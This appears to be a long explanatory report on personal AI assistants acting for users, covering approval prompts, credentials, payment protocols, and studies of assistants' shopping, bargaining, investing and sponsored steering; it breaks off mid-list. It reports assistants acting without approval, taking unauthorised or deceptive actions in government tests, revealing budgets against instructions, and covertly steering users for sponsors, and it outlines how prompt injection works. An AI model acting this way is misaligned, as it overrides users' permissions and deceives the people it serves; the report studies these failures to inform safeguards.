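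**Model error** occurs when the instruction is clear and the permission reasonable, but the model makes a mistake. Futurism's *Panic Stations* describes a case inside Meta in March 2026. An engineer asked an in-house assistant to analyse a colleague's technical question, and it posted its answer to the internal forum without his approval. Another employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no right to see. The assistant's only direct action was to post the answer.

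In a **prompt injection** attack, someone plants text in a web page, message or file, and the assistant mistakes it for an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable way to separate them. The attacker needs no password because the assistant already has the user's permission to act, and the more it is allowed to do, the more damage an attack can cause. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI assistants and similar systems, with possible defences, and is taking comments until 18 December. Chinese authorities had already restricted OpenClaw in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies, partly over prompt injection.

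Robb's evening involved an ambiguous request, a permission that was too broad and at least one model error. It involved no attacker at all.

There is little good evidence on how often any of this happens. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that assistants had taken unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, or about 16%. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, these included attempts to deceive real people, plant malicious instructions and attack software that others rely on. These acts are serious, and the rate is too high to treat them as freak events. But it comes from test cases, and the rate could be far lower for everyday errands such as making a dinner reservation. Neither Meta nor OpenAI seems to have published a comparable figure for Muse or Dots, and press reports can't be used to estimate one because they mostly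 cover failures.

### How often to ask

Having the user approve every action works badly in practice as a safeguard against an assistant's mistakes, because a user who is asked too often gets into the habit of tapping "yes" just to make the requests stop. NIST compares the problem to an attack on two-step login, in which a thief who has the password sends approval requests to the owner's phone until the owner gives in and approves one. Meta's executives gave Axios much the same reason for having Muse ask only about more sensitive actions.

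An approval prompt prevents a mistake only if it appears and the user notices the problem. Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 actions, 20 of which would harm its user. If it asks for approval of all 1,000, and the user properly reads one prompt in ten, the user will catch about two of the harmful actions. If it instead asks only about the 50 actions that look most consequential, 15 of which are harmful, and the user properly reads four prompts in five, the user will catch about 12.

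This depends heavily on the software choosing the right 50. If only two of the harmful actions are among them, the user catches fewer than two, which is slightly worse than with constant prompts. Muse treated sending a home address as a routine reply, so Robb got no prompt that evening.

The best time to ask for permission is just before a step that the user can't undo. With "Allow Always", users approve actions before they can judge them, and a request to confirm a sale is useless if the assistant has already shared the address.

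Even a well-timed prompt may fail if the user accepts whatever is on the screen. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied assistants whose picture of a user from earlier conversations overrides the user's current request. In an experiment with 360 participants, some received a letter that would suspend an arrangement when the instruction had been to cancel it. Of these, 75% sent the letter, including eleven who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel.

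The 75% isn't an error rate, since many of these people may have decided that suspension was fine, perhaps because the letter suggested it. The eleven are clearer failures because they had the final say over a letter that did something other than what they wanted, and they sent it. Other assistants in the experiment resisted openly, which is annoying but lets the user know about the objection. Fewer people completed the task with these assistants, but what they sent was faithful to the instruction.

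A promising compromise is for the assistant to list its intended actions in advance and the user to approve them together, which NIST calls a "flight plan". This is a safeguard only if software outside the model blocks any departure from the plan. Robb's plan might have told the assistant to answer questions about the keyboard, refuse any offer under the minimum price, and bring him any offer above it before naming a place. He would have had to review only the plan and, later, an offer above the minimum. Flight plans are less suited to unpredictable errands, which are largely what people want assistants for.

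### Limits, confirmations and logs

The simplest technical remedies are fixed rules that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output. With a spending cap, the payment service refuses any charge above a set amount. A minimum price would have blocked Muse's offer to take $100 less. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have kept the damage to the user's inbox minor. These rules are crude and will sometimes block something the user wanted. But persuasion can't change them, so they still work when an attacker's planted text has completely fooled the model.

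An assistant should ask for confirmation before every irreversible step, even under an "always allow" setting. It also helps to make fewer steps irreversible. Email software can keep deleted messages in a bin for 30 days and hold outgoing mail for a minute. When an account's email address is changed, the company can notify the old address and wait a day before the new one takes effect, which would have given the Instagram owners a chance to object. Sharing information can't be undone in this way once the recipient has read it.

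Activity logs help people find out afterwards what an assistant did. A useful entry records the action, the time, the permission that allowed it and what the assistant had just read. The software, not the model, should write the entry. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a further aim of tracing each action to the particular assistant and then to the person who delegated the authority. A log would have shown Robb the whole exchange, but only after the buyer had gone home, unless the software had also sent him an alert.

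### Credentials for one task, and identifiers

Most tokens today are too broad and last too long. A task-scoped credential is a revocable digital proof of authority that covers one task for a limited time. Suppose a woman who is moving house asks her assistant to change the postal address on her electricity account.

1. The assistant's software asks the electricity company for permission to make that one change.
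2. The company shows the customer the new address on its own page, where the assistant can't alter the wording, and she approves it.
3. The company issues a token that works only with its own systems, permits only this change and expires in fifteen minutes.
4. The software presents the token, together with a cryptographic proof that it is the program that received it. A thief who copied the token alone could do nothing with it.
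5. The company makes the change and records which assistant made it and for whom. The token then expires.

If an instruction planted in a web page now tells the assistant to close the account or read its bank details, the electricity company will refuse the request. NIST considers the basic components already available, namely short-lived tokens with narrow limits that work at only one service. Extensions to OAuth allow more detailed permissions, and other specifications aim to ensure that when one assistant passes part of a job to another, it passes on less authority than it has.

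Step 5 also requires an identifier, because a bank or shop would want to know who the user is, which company runs the assistant and what the user has authorised it to do. When an assistant logs in with its user's password, the shop sees only the user. NIST therefore wants every assistant to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

This is easier in an office, where the employer can register the assistants its staff use. A shop can't control which assistants its customers use, and may struggle to tell an assistant from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, is working on credentials that would tie an assistant to its user, but NIST says this work is still in its early phases. NIST also points out that people will go on sharing passwords if the secure method is harder.

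### The state of the standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is one of the most widely used standards for connecting models to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024, and a foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation now manages it. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the first version had no built-in authorisation system, and developers were left to add their own protections. Later revisions added an authorisation system based on OAuth, but developers can still leave it out.

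There is a case for making authorization optional, since a connector that reads a folder on the user's own computer hardly needs the same login procedure as one that reaches a bank. But the protocol leaves this decision to thousands of developers, many of them in a hurry, and the results have been uneven. Users who see that an assistant "supports MCP" know that it can connect to other software and data, but not whether those connections check its authority.

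In the United States, the main public effort to do better is at NIST. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched the programme in February 2026 under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) lists three strands of work: taking part in international standards bodies, encouraging open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of AI agents.

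The identity work has moved slowly. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents, and asked for comments by 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST's August post drew on them, and a second post on design principles followed in late October.

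In November, NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. NIST was still asking what the project should cover and whether a demonstration was the right approach, and it had not yet drafted a project description. So nine months after the launch, there was still no finished standard that a shop could use to recognise a customer's assistant. The project is also aimed mainly at organisations rather than individuals like Robb.

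In October, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten practices for incidents in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. They include monitoring, keeping evidence, shutting the activity down and telling the people affected. The practices are voluntary and are meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable systems, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such systems.

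### What these measures cannot fix

Even with a perfect credential proving that it was Robb's assistant and was allowed to answer his Marketplace messages, Muse would still have sent "Yep I'm here!" Credentials and identifiers establish who is acting and within what limits, but not whether a permitted action is wise, honest or what the user would have wanted.

A series of permitted steps can also produce a result that nobody approved. One reader of NIST's August post commented that an assistant may switch tools, reach new data or hand work to another assistant while each permission remains valid. Asking the user at each change would bring back the constant prompts. Checking each step against the original purpose would require software that can interpret that purpose, most likely another language model, which could also be wrong.

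NIST warns that even an assistant with strictly limited authority may gain more by exploiting a security flaw or finding a forgotten password. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), the security expert Hed Kovetz worries that assistants may "go beyond the scope of what they are told to do". He doesn't trust Muse or Dots with his email, bank details or health records. Keeping assistants out of sensitive accounts is sensible, but it means giving up much of what people want an assistant for.

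Logs may show precisely what happened and still leave open who should pay for it, which is a matter for the law.

### The privacy cost of identifiers

Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare prices at three fertility clinics. A person could browse the clinics' websites without giving a name. If the assistant presents the same identifier at each clinic, the clinics, or an advertising company that works for all three, can tell that one person visited them all. If the identifier can also be traced to a verified name, the visits are no longer anonymous. The organisation that issues or checks identifiers could learn of every service the assistant contacts.

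Detailed logs add to the risk. To show why an assistant sent a message, a log has to include much of what the assistant read first, which may include a friend's letter or a test result. Genasci Smith and colleagues want regulators to be able to trace assistants across platforms and hold someone responsible for harm. A company could use the same system to track its customers unless the designers take care to prevent it.

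Some of this is avoidable. An assistant can use a different identifier with each service, so that two clinics can't match their records. It can prove a single fact, for example that its user is an adult or has authorised spending of up to $50, without giving the user's name. An independent body could hold the link between identifier and person and release it only under a court order. Each of these measures makes tracing slower and more expensive, which is a drawback when an assistant has just emptied someone's account. Services could reasonably demand different information depending on what the assistant is trying to do. A clinic can quote a price without knowing who is asking, but a bank needs to know whose money it is moving.

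## Buying, bargaining and investing for the user

An assistant that spends a user's money has to stay within its permission and also get reasonable value, which is harder to check. A user who asked for headphones can see that they arrived and cost less than the limit, but not that an equally good pair on the same page was $20 cheaper.

### The steps of a purchase

Suppose a man asks his assistant for wireless headphones under $120. The purchase has five steps.

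1. **Search.** The assistant turns the request into queries and collects lists of products. Anything the search misses is out of the running.
2. **Comparison.** It reads prices, ratings, delivery times and descriptions. Sellers wrote much of this text.
3. **Choice.** The man gave only a product and a price limit, so the model has to guess how much he cares about battery life or comfort.
4. **Payment.** The assistant sends the shop a means of payment, usually after the user approves.
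5. **Dispute.** If the wrong headphones arrive, someone has to request a refund and may have to show what the man asked for.

An approval prompt usually comes at the fourth step, after the assistant has ruled out almost every option the user might have preferred. Approval therefore mainly protects the user against an unwanted charge.

Muse and Dots both shop for their users. Dots' Wallet feature asks for approval before a purchase, and Muse should ask before most of them. Both assistants have just launched in the United Kingdom. In The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026), a Meta director describes using Muse to find a discounted jumper and to buy earrings on the second-hand marketplace Vinted. The article also reports that Muse's daily users rose from 2.1 million in early October to 5.2 million by the end of November, but it doesn't give the number who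 buy anything.

### A purchase with a price cap

Card payments were built for a person who clicks "buy" on a website. When an assistant clicks instead, the shop can't tell whether the user authorised the purchase, whether the order matches what the user wanted, or who is responsible if it doesn't. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to solve these problems with signed records.

The guide *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* gives the example of a user who wants two tickets as soon as they go on sale, for at most $150 each. It uses terminology from an older version of the protocol. Under the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would run roughly as follows.

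1. The assistant drafts two records called mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. They contain the limits: this concert, two tickets, no more than $150 each, valid until Friday.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the limits to the user, who approves them with a digital signature. The trusted surface has to be ordinary software, not a language model, so the assistant can't misreport what the user is signing. The mandates also contain the assistant's own cryptographic key, which stops other programs from using them.
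3. When sales open, the ticket seller sends a signed offer of two tickets at $140 each.
4. The assistant signs a final pair of mandates. A hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the offer, ties them to that exact offer.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the limits before it releases anything the seller can charge. The seller checks the order in the same way. At $160 a ticket the checks would fail and the sale would stop.
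6. The seller and the payment company return signed receipts.

If the user later disputes the charge, these records show what the user approved, what the seller offered and what the assistant accepted. The cap still applies if the model makes a mistake.

But the cap doesn't ensure that the tickets are a good buy. The assistant could pay $149 for a seat behind a pillar when better ones cost $90, and the purchase would still pass every check. If it drafted the mandates for the wrong night and the user signed without noticing, the records would prove that the user had consented. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) makes a related criticism, that a detailed record doesn't help someone whose assistant bought something they hadn't approved. The specification leaves the handling of disputes to others.

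AP2 also works only where shops and payment companies support it, and it is one of several protocols for AI assistants. It works with Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which lets an assistant find products, fill a basket and follow an order without a custom connection to each shop. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, counted only 26 sites that had adopted UCP by September. OpenAI has an Agentic Commerce Protocol. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service assistants, lead a Personal Agent Protocol, according to クラウド Watch's *乱立するエージェント標準の本命になれるか MetaとSierraが主導する「Personal Agent Protocol」* (2026). PYMNTS (2026), in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, expects no single winner and advises merchants not to wait for one. For now, many purchases will probably go through ordinary checkout pages, with no signed record of the user's limits.

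### What assistants pick

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how assistants choose products in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight real Amazon products, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something suitable for a typical person, about 500 times in each of eight product categories.

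All three models were more likely to choose products that were cheaper, better rated or in the top row. Each model also chose more often from certain columns, which differed between models. Moving a product from the bottom right corner, where Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 4.5% of the time, to the middle of the top row made the model about five times as likely to choose it.

The researchers' statistical model puts a price on this. It gives each product a score, and a higher score makes the product a likelier choice. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score, while price subtracted 1.623 times its natural logarithm. A price increase therefore cancels out the better position when

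1.623 × ln(new price ÷ old price) = 1.224,

which gives a price ratio of about 2.1. In other words, a product in the top row could cost twice as much and sell as well as it would in the bottom row. The same calculation allows a price increase of only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experimenters kept their price changes modest, so the doubling is probably an extrapolation, but the effect is clearly large.

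Telling the models to ignore a listing's position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain list instead of a web page. The models also sometimes failed to choose the cheapest of otherwise identical listings. When one of eight was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time, and less often when the price difference was larger.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a whole market in which assistants acted for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers' assistants looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, and got no value from an order that lacked any of them. The researchers measured the value of successful orders minus the prices paid.

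When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 also cut customers' gains, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses listed.

The order of search results had little effect on the leading models in this market, which seems to contradict the mock shop. The order in which sellers replied had a large effect. Depending on the model and market, the models accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never the third. Taking the first acceptable offer is fine when the offers are similar, but it costs the user money when the quickest seller isn't the cheapest. If enough customers use such assistants,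 sellers will spend on fast replies instead of better products.

Sellers can also influence an assistant with a single sentence. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products, one with an extra line such as "Only a few left in stock." They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on headphones and coffee machines, mostly with older models. At equal prices, six kinds of added wording each led models to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but the price increase needed to reduce this to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the most effective wording, a model could therefore be as likely to choose headphones priced at about $121 as a matched pair at $100.

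Some of that premium may be reasonable, since a product that 10,000 people bought may well be better, if the claim is true. But one of the largest premiums came from saying "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which means the same thing.

None of these three experiments used the models behind Muse and Dots, and newer models may do better. The experiments also had no human shoppers for comparison, and people favour the top of the page too, so the results can't show that assistants choose worse than their users would. They do suggest a simple safeguard, which is for the software to shuffle the options, run the model again, and tell the user if the answer changes. The software could also make the assistant collect several offers before it accepts one.

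### Bargaining

Most shops have fixed prices, so bargaining matters mainly for cars, homes, second-hand goods and bills such as broadband. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models by having them haggle with one another over real electronics, vehicles and property. Both assistants had the retail price. The buyer's assistant also had its user's budget, and the seller's had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

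Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the user's budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the other seven models in 0.4% to 4.8%. This never happened when the budget was at or above the retail price, so users with the least to spend were most at risk.

When given a generous budget, several models paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer's assistant revealed it, against its instructions. Even without these mistakes, assistants haggled less when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Users can protect themselves by giving the assistant a limit below the most they would pay.

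Newer models keep to their limits better. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each against a simulated opponent with a secret limit. Seven models never broke a hard rule, such as their own price limit, and the worst model broke one in about 2% of negotiations.

The models still differed a lot in the deals they got. Suppose a seller would accept $80 and a buyer would pay $100, so there is $20 to divide. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached a deal, it captured about 70% of that range, so as a buyer it would pay about $86. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached a deal slightly more often but captured only 52%, so it would pay about $89.60. An assistant that nearly always reaches a deal may be doing so by accepting worse terms.

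Every model also did worse when the opponent's messages carried real clues about its attitude. Friendly messages seemed to draw out concessions. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, in deals with several terms to settle, assistants could work out what the other side valued but didn't reliably use it to their advantage, and the opening offers largely determined the result.

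### The cost of having the weaker model

Zhu and colleagues compared deals in which one side had a weaker model with deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with one received 7% to 14% less. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates these figures, and they may not apply to inexpensive items such as used bicycles.

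The best evidence on ordinary goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company had Claude interview 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy or sell, gave each person $100, and let their assistants trade for a week without consulting them. People exchanged the goods from only one run, in which the assistants made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One man's assistant bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

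Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

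People barely noticed the difference between the two models' deals. They rated them almost equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs preferred their results with Haiku. Telling the assistant to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

The people and the items were real, but goods were exchanged only on the terms of a run in which Opus represented everyone. The price gap between models therefore comes from simulated deals. The traders were also colleagues at the company that makes both models, and strangers and professional sellers would probably bargain harder.

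*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results, and found that every model did worse as a buyer when the seller had a monopoly. Assistants may help people in a weak bargaining position and hurt those in a strong one. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of business purchasing, all nine models pulled the result towards an even split. In theory, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller would get about 13% of the gains, but the models' buyers got 40%. When the buyer had the advantage, they got 71% instead of the predicted 91%.

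### Delegated investing

Investments take longer to go wrong than purchases. Suppose a woman has $25,000 and wants $40,000 in five years for a deposit on a home.

1. **Goal.** She tells the assistant the amount, the date and what she can add each month.
2. **Risk limit.** She says she could stand to lose 10%. The assistant has to turn this into a choice of investments. If it plans for a 30% fall in shares and keeps the rest in cash, it can put at most a third of her money in shares, because a third of 30% is 10%. A worse crash would still break the limit.
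3. **Order.** It chooses a fund and places an order with a broker. A limit order sets the worst price she will accept, while a market order takes whatever price is available.
4. **Monitoring.** If shares rise until they are half of her savings, the assistant sells some to restore the limit. It should also reduce the risk as the purchase approaches, and ask again if she loses her job.

If an assistant buys headphones for a user, the user can tell within a day whether they work. The user can't judge the assistant's investing by its early results, because a sensible portfolio can lose money for two years and a reckless one can make money. The user also can't return shares that have fallen in value, as they might return headphones.

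Robo-advisers, such as Betterment and Wealthfront in the United States, were investing for customers long before today's assistants existed. They mostly follow fixed rules. The customer answers questions and approves a level of risk, and the software then trades without asking about each order. Muse and Dots launched as helpers with errands, bills and purchases, not as portfolio managers. An assistant that can operate a browser could in principle fill in a broker's order form, but a user who allows this should insist on approving every order, because a language model can misread a risk limit just as it can misread an instruction such as "not in the morning".

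### When many assistants give the same advice

When one person follows bad advice to sell, only that person loses, but a hundred thousand people following it on the same morning can drive down the price for themselves and everyone else who holds the investment.

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people each hold $10,000 of the same small fund, and each has a one-in-ten chance of selling half on a day of bad news. Average total sales are $50 million whether people decide independently or together, but the distribution of total sales is very different in the two cases.

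| Who decides | What happens on a day of bad news | Chance that everyone sells ($500 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | Sales of about $50 million | Practically none |
| One model for everyone | Usually no sales, sometimes $500 million | 1 in 10 |
| Five equally popular models, independently | No sales on 59% of days, $100 million on 33%, more on 8% | 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose other investors will buy $100 million a day at roughly the current price, and each further $100 million sold that day lowers the price by 1%. When everyone sells, the price falls by 4%. If other people's assistants have orders to sell after a 3% fall, they sell too, and the price falls further.

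The example exaggerates by assuming that a model gives everyone the same advice, whatever their age or goals, and that everyone follows it. But it understates how much the five models' errors would overlap, since they were trained on much of the same text and use the same news. The effect also depends heavily on the size of the market. Sales of $500 million would hardly affect the share prices of the largest American companies but could make a small company's share price collapse.

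The shopping simulations offer some indirect support for the worry. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that shopping assistants' biases are uniform and predictable, whereas people's mistakes vary more. Allouah and colleagues found that the models never bought some brands of stapler. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and demand shifted between products that hadn't changed. A similar update to a popular investment assistant could lead many people to trade in the same week. But these experiments involved shopping for staplers and watches, so they don't show how likely a crash is.

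In August 2007, several American hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily within days. The usual explanation is that one or more of them sold quickly, which pushed down the prices of shares the others also held and forced them to sell too. This shows that similar strategies can fail together, although those funds had borrowed heavily and most small savers haven't. There seems to be no documented case yet of consumer assistants moving a financial market.

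### The case for automated advice

People already invest badly without AI assistants, and they often make the same mistakes at the same time. They buy after prices rise, sell in a panic and pay too much for advice. The economists Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied about 66,000 American households with accounts at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. An assistant that talked them out of most trades would have saved them a lot of money.

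Automated investment advice can also be cheap. A human adviser commonly charges about 1% of the portfolio a year, and a robo-adviser about a quarter of that. On $50,000 that grows by 5% a year before fees, the lower fee leaves the investor with about $17,000 more after 20 years. Many people with small savings can't get a human adviser at any reasonable price, so without a robo-adviser they would have to guess or rely on a tip from a relative.

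This reply is strong for advice to spread money widely, keep costs low and leave the investments alone. If millions of people get that advice from the same model, they trade less, and a crash may even be milder because fewer of them panic. The reply is much weaker for an assistant that reacts to each day's news, since frequent trading costs its user money and makes simultaneous selling more likely. Limiting how often an assistant may trade would help with both problems, and spreading large groups of orders over several days would help with simultaneous selling.

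## Steering users toward products that pay the provider

Sponsored steering occurs when an assistant promotes options because they earn money for its provider or for a third party that pays. This differs from a shopping assistant mistakenly favouring the top row of a page, which doesn't necessarily profit anyone. Sponsored steering can look exactly like ordinary advice to the user.

### How money gets into the advice

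Suppose a woman asks a travel site's assistant for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the site earns more if she flies with a partner airline. The site can let this financial interest influence the assistant's advice in several ways.

- It can add an instruction, such as "prioritise our partner airlines", to the standing text that the model receives before every request. The user never sees this text.
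- It can tell the model what commission each airline pays and leave the model to weigh it.
- It can put partner flights first in the list that the assistant's search tool returns. The model may then give honest advice about a slanted list.
- It can train the model on sales. If training rewards conversations that end in a partner booking, the model learns to produce more of them.

An auditor with access to the site's systems could read an instruction or inspect a ranking rule. A preference instilled through training is much harder to check, because it isn't written down as an instruction or rule.

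Search engines also sell the best positions, but search adverts are separate from the other results, so users can scroll past them, block them or learn to distrust that part of the page. This protection is far from perfect, since many people fail to recognise them. It mostly disappears in a conversation, because the user cannot skip the advert without skipping the answer. The same model answers the question, picks the products and describes them in words that fit what the user has just told it.

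### The trade-off as a sum

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, treat an assistant's choice as a weighted sum:

value of an option = β × benefit to the user + γ × benefit to the company

The weights β and γ set how much each side counts, and the assistant tends to recommend the option with the higher total.

Suppose two flights are the same for the user except in price. One costs $600 and pays the booking site no commission. The other, from a partner airline, costs $1,000 and pays the site 10%. If the user takes the partner flight, she loses $400 and the site gains $100. If the assistant gives weight β to the user's money and γ to the site's, the weighted total changes by −400β + 100γ. The assistant therefore favors the partner flight only if γ is more than four times β, so that it values a dollar for the site above four dollars for the user, a weighting few companies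 would defend in public.

Now suppose the partner flight costs $620. The user loses $20 and the site gains $62. Even an assistant that counts the user's money three times as heavily as the site's would recommend the partner flight, because 3 × 20 is less than 62. The incentive to steer is therefore strongest when the price difference is small, which is also when users are least likely to notice the steering.

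The version that Wu and colleagues fitted to real models has two refinements. It divides prices by the user's wealth, since $400 matters less to a rich person, and it adds a constant, α, for any lean towards the sponsored option that has nothing to do with either side's gains. For the first pair of flights:

log-odds of recommending the partner = α + β × (600 − 1,000) ÷ wealth + γ × (10% of 1,000)

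The researchers varied the commission between 1% and 20% and the user's wealth between $400 and $200,000. Most models leaned towards the sponsored flight from the start. Most also responded to the flight's cost relative to the user's wealth, but they responded much less consistently to the size of the commission. The models seem to have been following the prompt more than trying to increase the site's profit. A cap on commissions might change what companies ask models to do, but it probably wouldn't do much to change how models respond once asked.

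### The bookshop experiment

The best evidence on how people respond comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored". These books were therefore no better or worse on average than the rest, and someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

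Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score in the table is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top, unlabelled | 22.4% | 2.9% |
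| Chat with sponsored books shown first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chat did not significantly change how many people chose sponsored books, but instructing the model to persuade them did. Compared with the search page, chats with that instruction redirected about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book (38.8 percentage points out of 77.6). The five models didn't differ significantly from one another, so the effect isn't specific to one company's product.

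Most people who missed the steering never suspected any. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive models reported bias, but those who did usually identified the book the model was promoting. When the models concealed their persuasion, people chose sponsored books a third less often, and the detection score roughly halved. A company worried about its reputation might therefore prefer concealment, even with fewer sponsored choices.

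The models praised sponsored books lavishly and tied them to the reader's stated tastes, but they rarely made outright false claims. The models also attached warnings to the other books or described them in a flat line, like a genre label. On average, a sponsored book got 67 more words than an unsponsored one. Readers chose sponsored books most often in the conversations where the models talked down the alternatives most. The researchers didn't control which tactics a model used, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that an assistant can sell one product largely by describing the others blandly.

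After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book hardly changed in the search condition. It fell by 3.2 percentage points where the chat had only placed sponsored books first, and by about 5 points in all three persuasion conditions, so roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book in those three conditions gave it up.

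Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign that the models had created real conviction. Another possible explanation is that the catalogue came from readers' lists of the decade's best books, so someone steered from one to another lost very little. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how people would behave with $400 of their own money at stake, since the book was free to them. (Because of logistical problems, participants eventually received the book's price in cash, but they made their choices expecting a book.) On the other hand, a real advertiser would promote products to the people most likely to want them, which might work better than promoting them at random.

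### Why the labels did so little

The labelled condition gives reason to doubt that disclosure will solve the problem. Participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, then saw "Sponsored" beside each promoted product, and more than half still chose one of these.

Labels may modestly reduce sponsored choices, but the experiment was too small to establish this. The rate of sponsored choices was 61.2% without labels and 55.5% with them. That difference was not statistically significant, and the standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The comparison is also weaker because the labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one. Even a 12-point fall would leave the rate at more than twice that on the search page.

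Salvi and colleagues suspect that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't use it to judge the chatbot's advice. Several of their results fit this. The label didn't change how the models wrote, except that it occasionally led one to present sponsorship as a mark of quality. The full explanation afterwards put off participants who had seen the label as much as everyone else, which would be odd if they had already understood from the label what the chatbot was doing.

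The tactics suggest another reason. A label marks only the sponsored product, but the models did much of their steering through what they wrote about the unsponsored ones, such as a lukewarm sentence about a good book.

The labelled participants' average detection score was 35.1%, so seeing a label did not reliably make them aware of what was happening. This weakens the argument that labels exist to inform people rather than put them off, and that a reader who sees one and still wants the book has lost nothing.

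The researchers think labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims, having independent auditors check the instructions that models receive, and restricting persuasive techniques. A duty of loyalty to the user would go further. A more informative label, such as "This flight is sponsored and costs $400 more than a similar one", might also help, but the experiment didn't test anything like it.

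### Costlier flights and payday loans

Salvi and colleagues ordered their models to persuade. Wu and colleagues wanted to know what models do with a gentler request, when the user's interest and the company's conflict. They identified seven such conflicts, in which an assistant might:

- recommend an expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheap one;
- interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsored alternative;
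- slant a comparison with false or flowery language;
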